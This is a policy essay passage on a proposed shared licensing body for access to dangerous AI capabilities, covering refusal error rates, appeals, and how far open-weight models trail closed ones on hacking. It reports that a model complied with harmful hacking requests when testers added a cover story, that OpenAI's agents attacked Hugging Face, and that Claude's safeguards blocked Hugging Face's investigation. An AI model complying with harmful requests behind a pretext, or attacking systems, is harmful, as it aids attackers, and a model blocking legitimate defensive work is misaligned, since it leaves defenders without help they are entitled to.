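The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that safety regulation would protect large developers from newer ones. It compares Amodei's plans to railway cartels, which lobbied for the publication of freight rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. A shared vetting standard would similarly stop developers from winning customers by admitting people whom their competitors refuse. That is its purpose, since customers who shop for the laxest developer are a danger to everyone else. But because the standard would also limit competition, it matters a great deal who writes the criteria.

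The independent majority, the supervisor's review and the separate figures for small applicants all help here. A shared office might even help new developers, which could accept licensed users without building their own vetting departments. The levy addresses another of the magazine's complaints, that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Under the levy, a developer would neither choose nor directly pay the people who check its customers.

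These choices don't deal with requirements that sound neutral but cost small applicants a far larger share of their income. If insurance, managed devices and background checks cost $10,000 a year, they would take a tenth of the income of a tester who earns $100,000, but a thousandth of the revenue of a firm that takes in $10 million. Many lone testers would give up before the body could refuse them, so it should also count applicants who never finish.

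### When one refusal counts everywhere

A tester whom OpenAI turns away today may still get access at Anthropic. Suppose each company wrongly refuses 5 per cent of honest applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 10,000 honest people who applied to both companies, about 25 would be refused by both, while a single licensing body with the same error rate would refuse 500.

An appeal to a fresh reviewer would bring the 500 back down to 25 but would also give criminals a second chance. If each check stops 90 per cent of criminals, 19 per cent get past at least one of two checks, whether the second is another developer's or an appeal. A shared office with an appeal therefore screens newcomers no better than the present arrangement when there are only two developers. Its advantage grows with the number of developers, and it can also bar proven abusers from every developer. An appeal should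 also be more accurate than a second application elsewhere if the applicant has to supply new evidence.

Appeals won't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as a belief that people who work alone are too risky. Separate companies can disagree about that, and the body should preserve some of this disagreement by making its refusals binding only for the most dangerous tools. Developers could still offer less dangerous tools to people it had turned down.

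### Users who download a model instead

Refused users can also turn to open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap may have narrowed since then. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model on 3 December matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. He counted only publicly released models, and laboratories may have reached the same level sooner in private.

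The gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier is wider for hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, six to seven months behind.

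GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a restriction can become less effective. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners in April. In tests Anthropic published in late September, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests, but complied 64 per cent of the time when the testers added a cover story.

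The free-market R Street Institute argues that limiting access doesn't keep capable models from attackers and only shuts out defenders that developers haven't selected. That is largely true of abilities that open models have already matched, but less true of the newest closed models. The AI security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attack scenarios, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 in a similar but not identical test.

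Many people who download the best open models can't run them. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and the suggested set-up for serving it uses at least 64 specialized chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users therefore rent such models from a hosting company, which could check their licences. A government or well-funded criminal group with its own machines would escape that check.

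Open models would also reduce the harm from a wrong refusal. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used an open GLM model to investigate because Claude's safeguards blocked its requests. A tester whom the body had refused could also use an open model, though it would be somewhat weaker.

For hacking, a licence mainly gives defenders a head start of about six and a half months. The licensing body would have to work quickly, because an honest tester who spent two months on appeals would lose nearly a third of that lead. The body should also stop requiring a licence for any ability that a widely available open model has matched, since the requirement would then mostly burden people who obey it. CAISI, which already tests open models, could judge when that has happened.

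Retiring licences in this way would be much more dangerous in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter. If a model that could help make a pathogen became free to download, the licensing body could not recall it. Only a decision about releasing the model could prevent that, and the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
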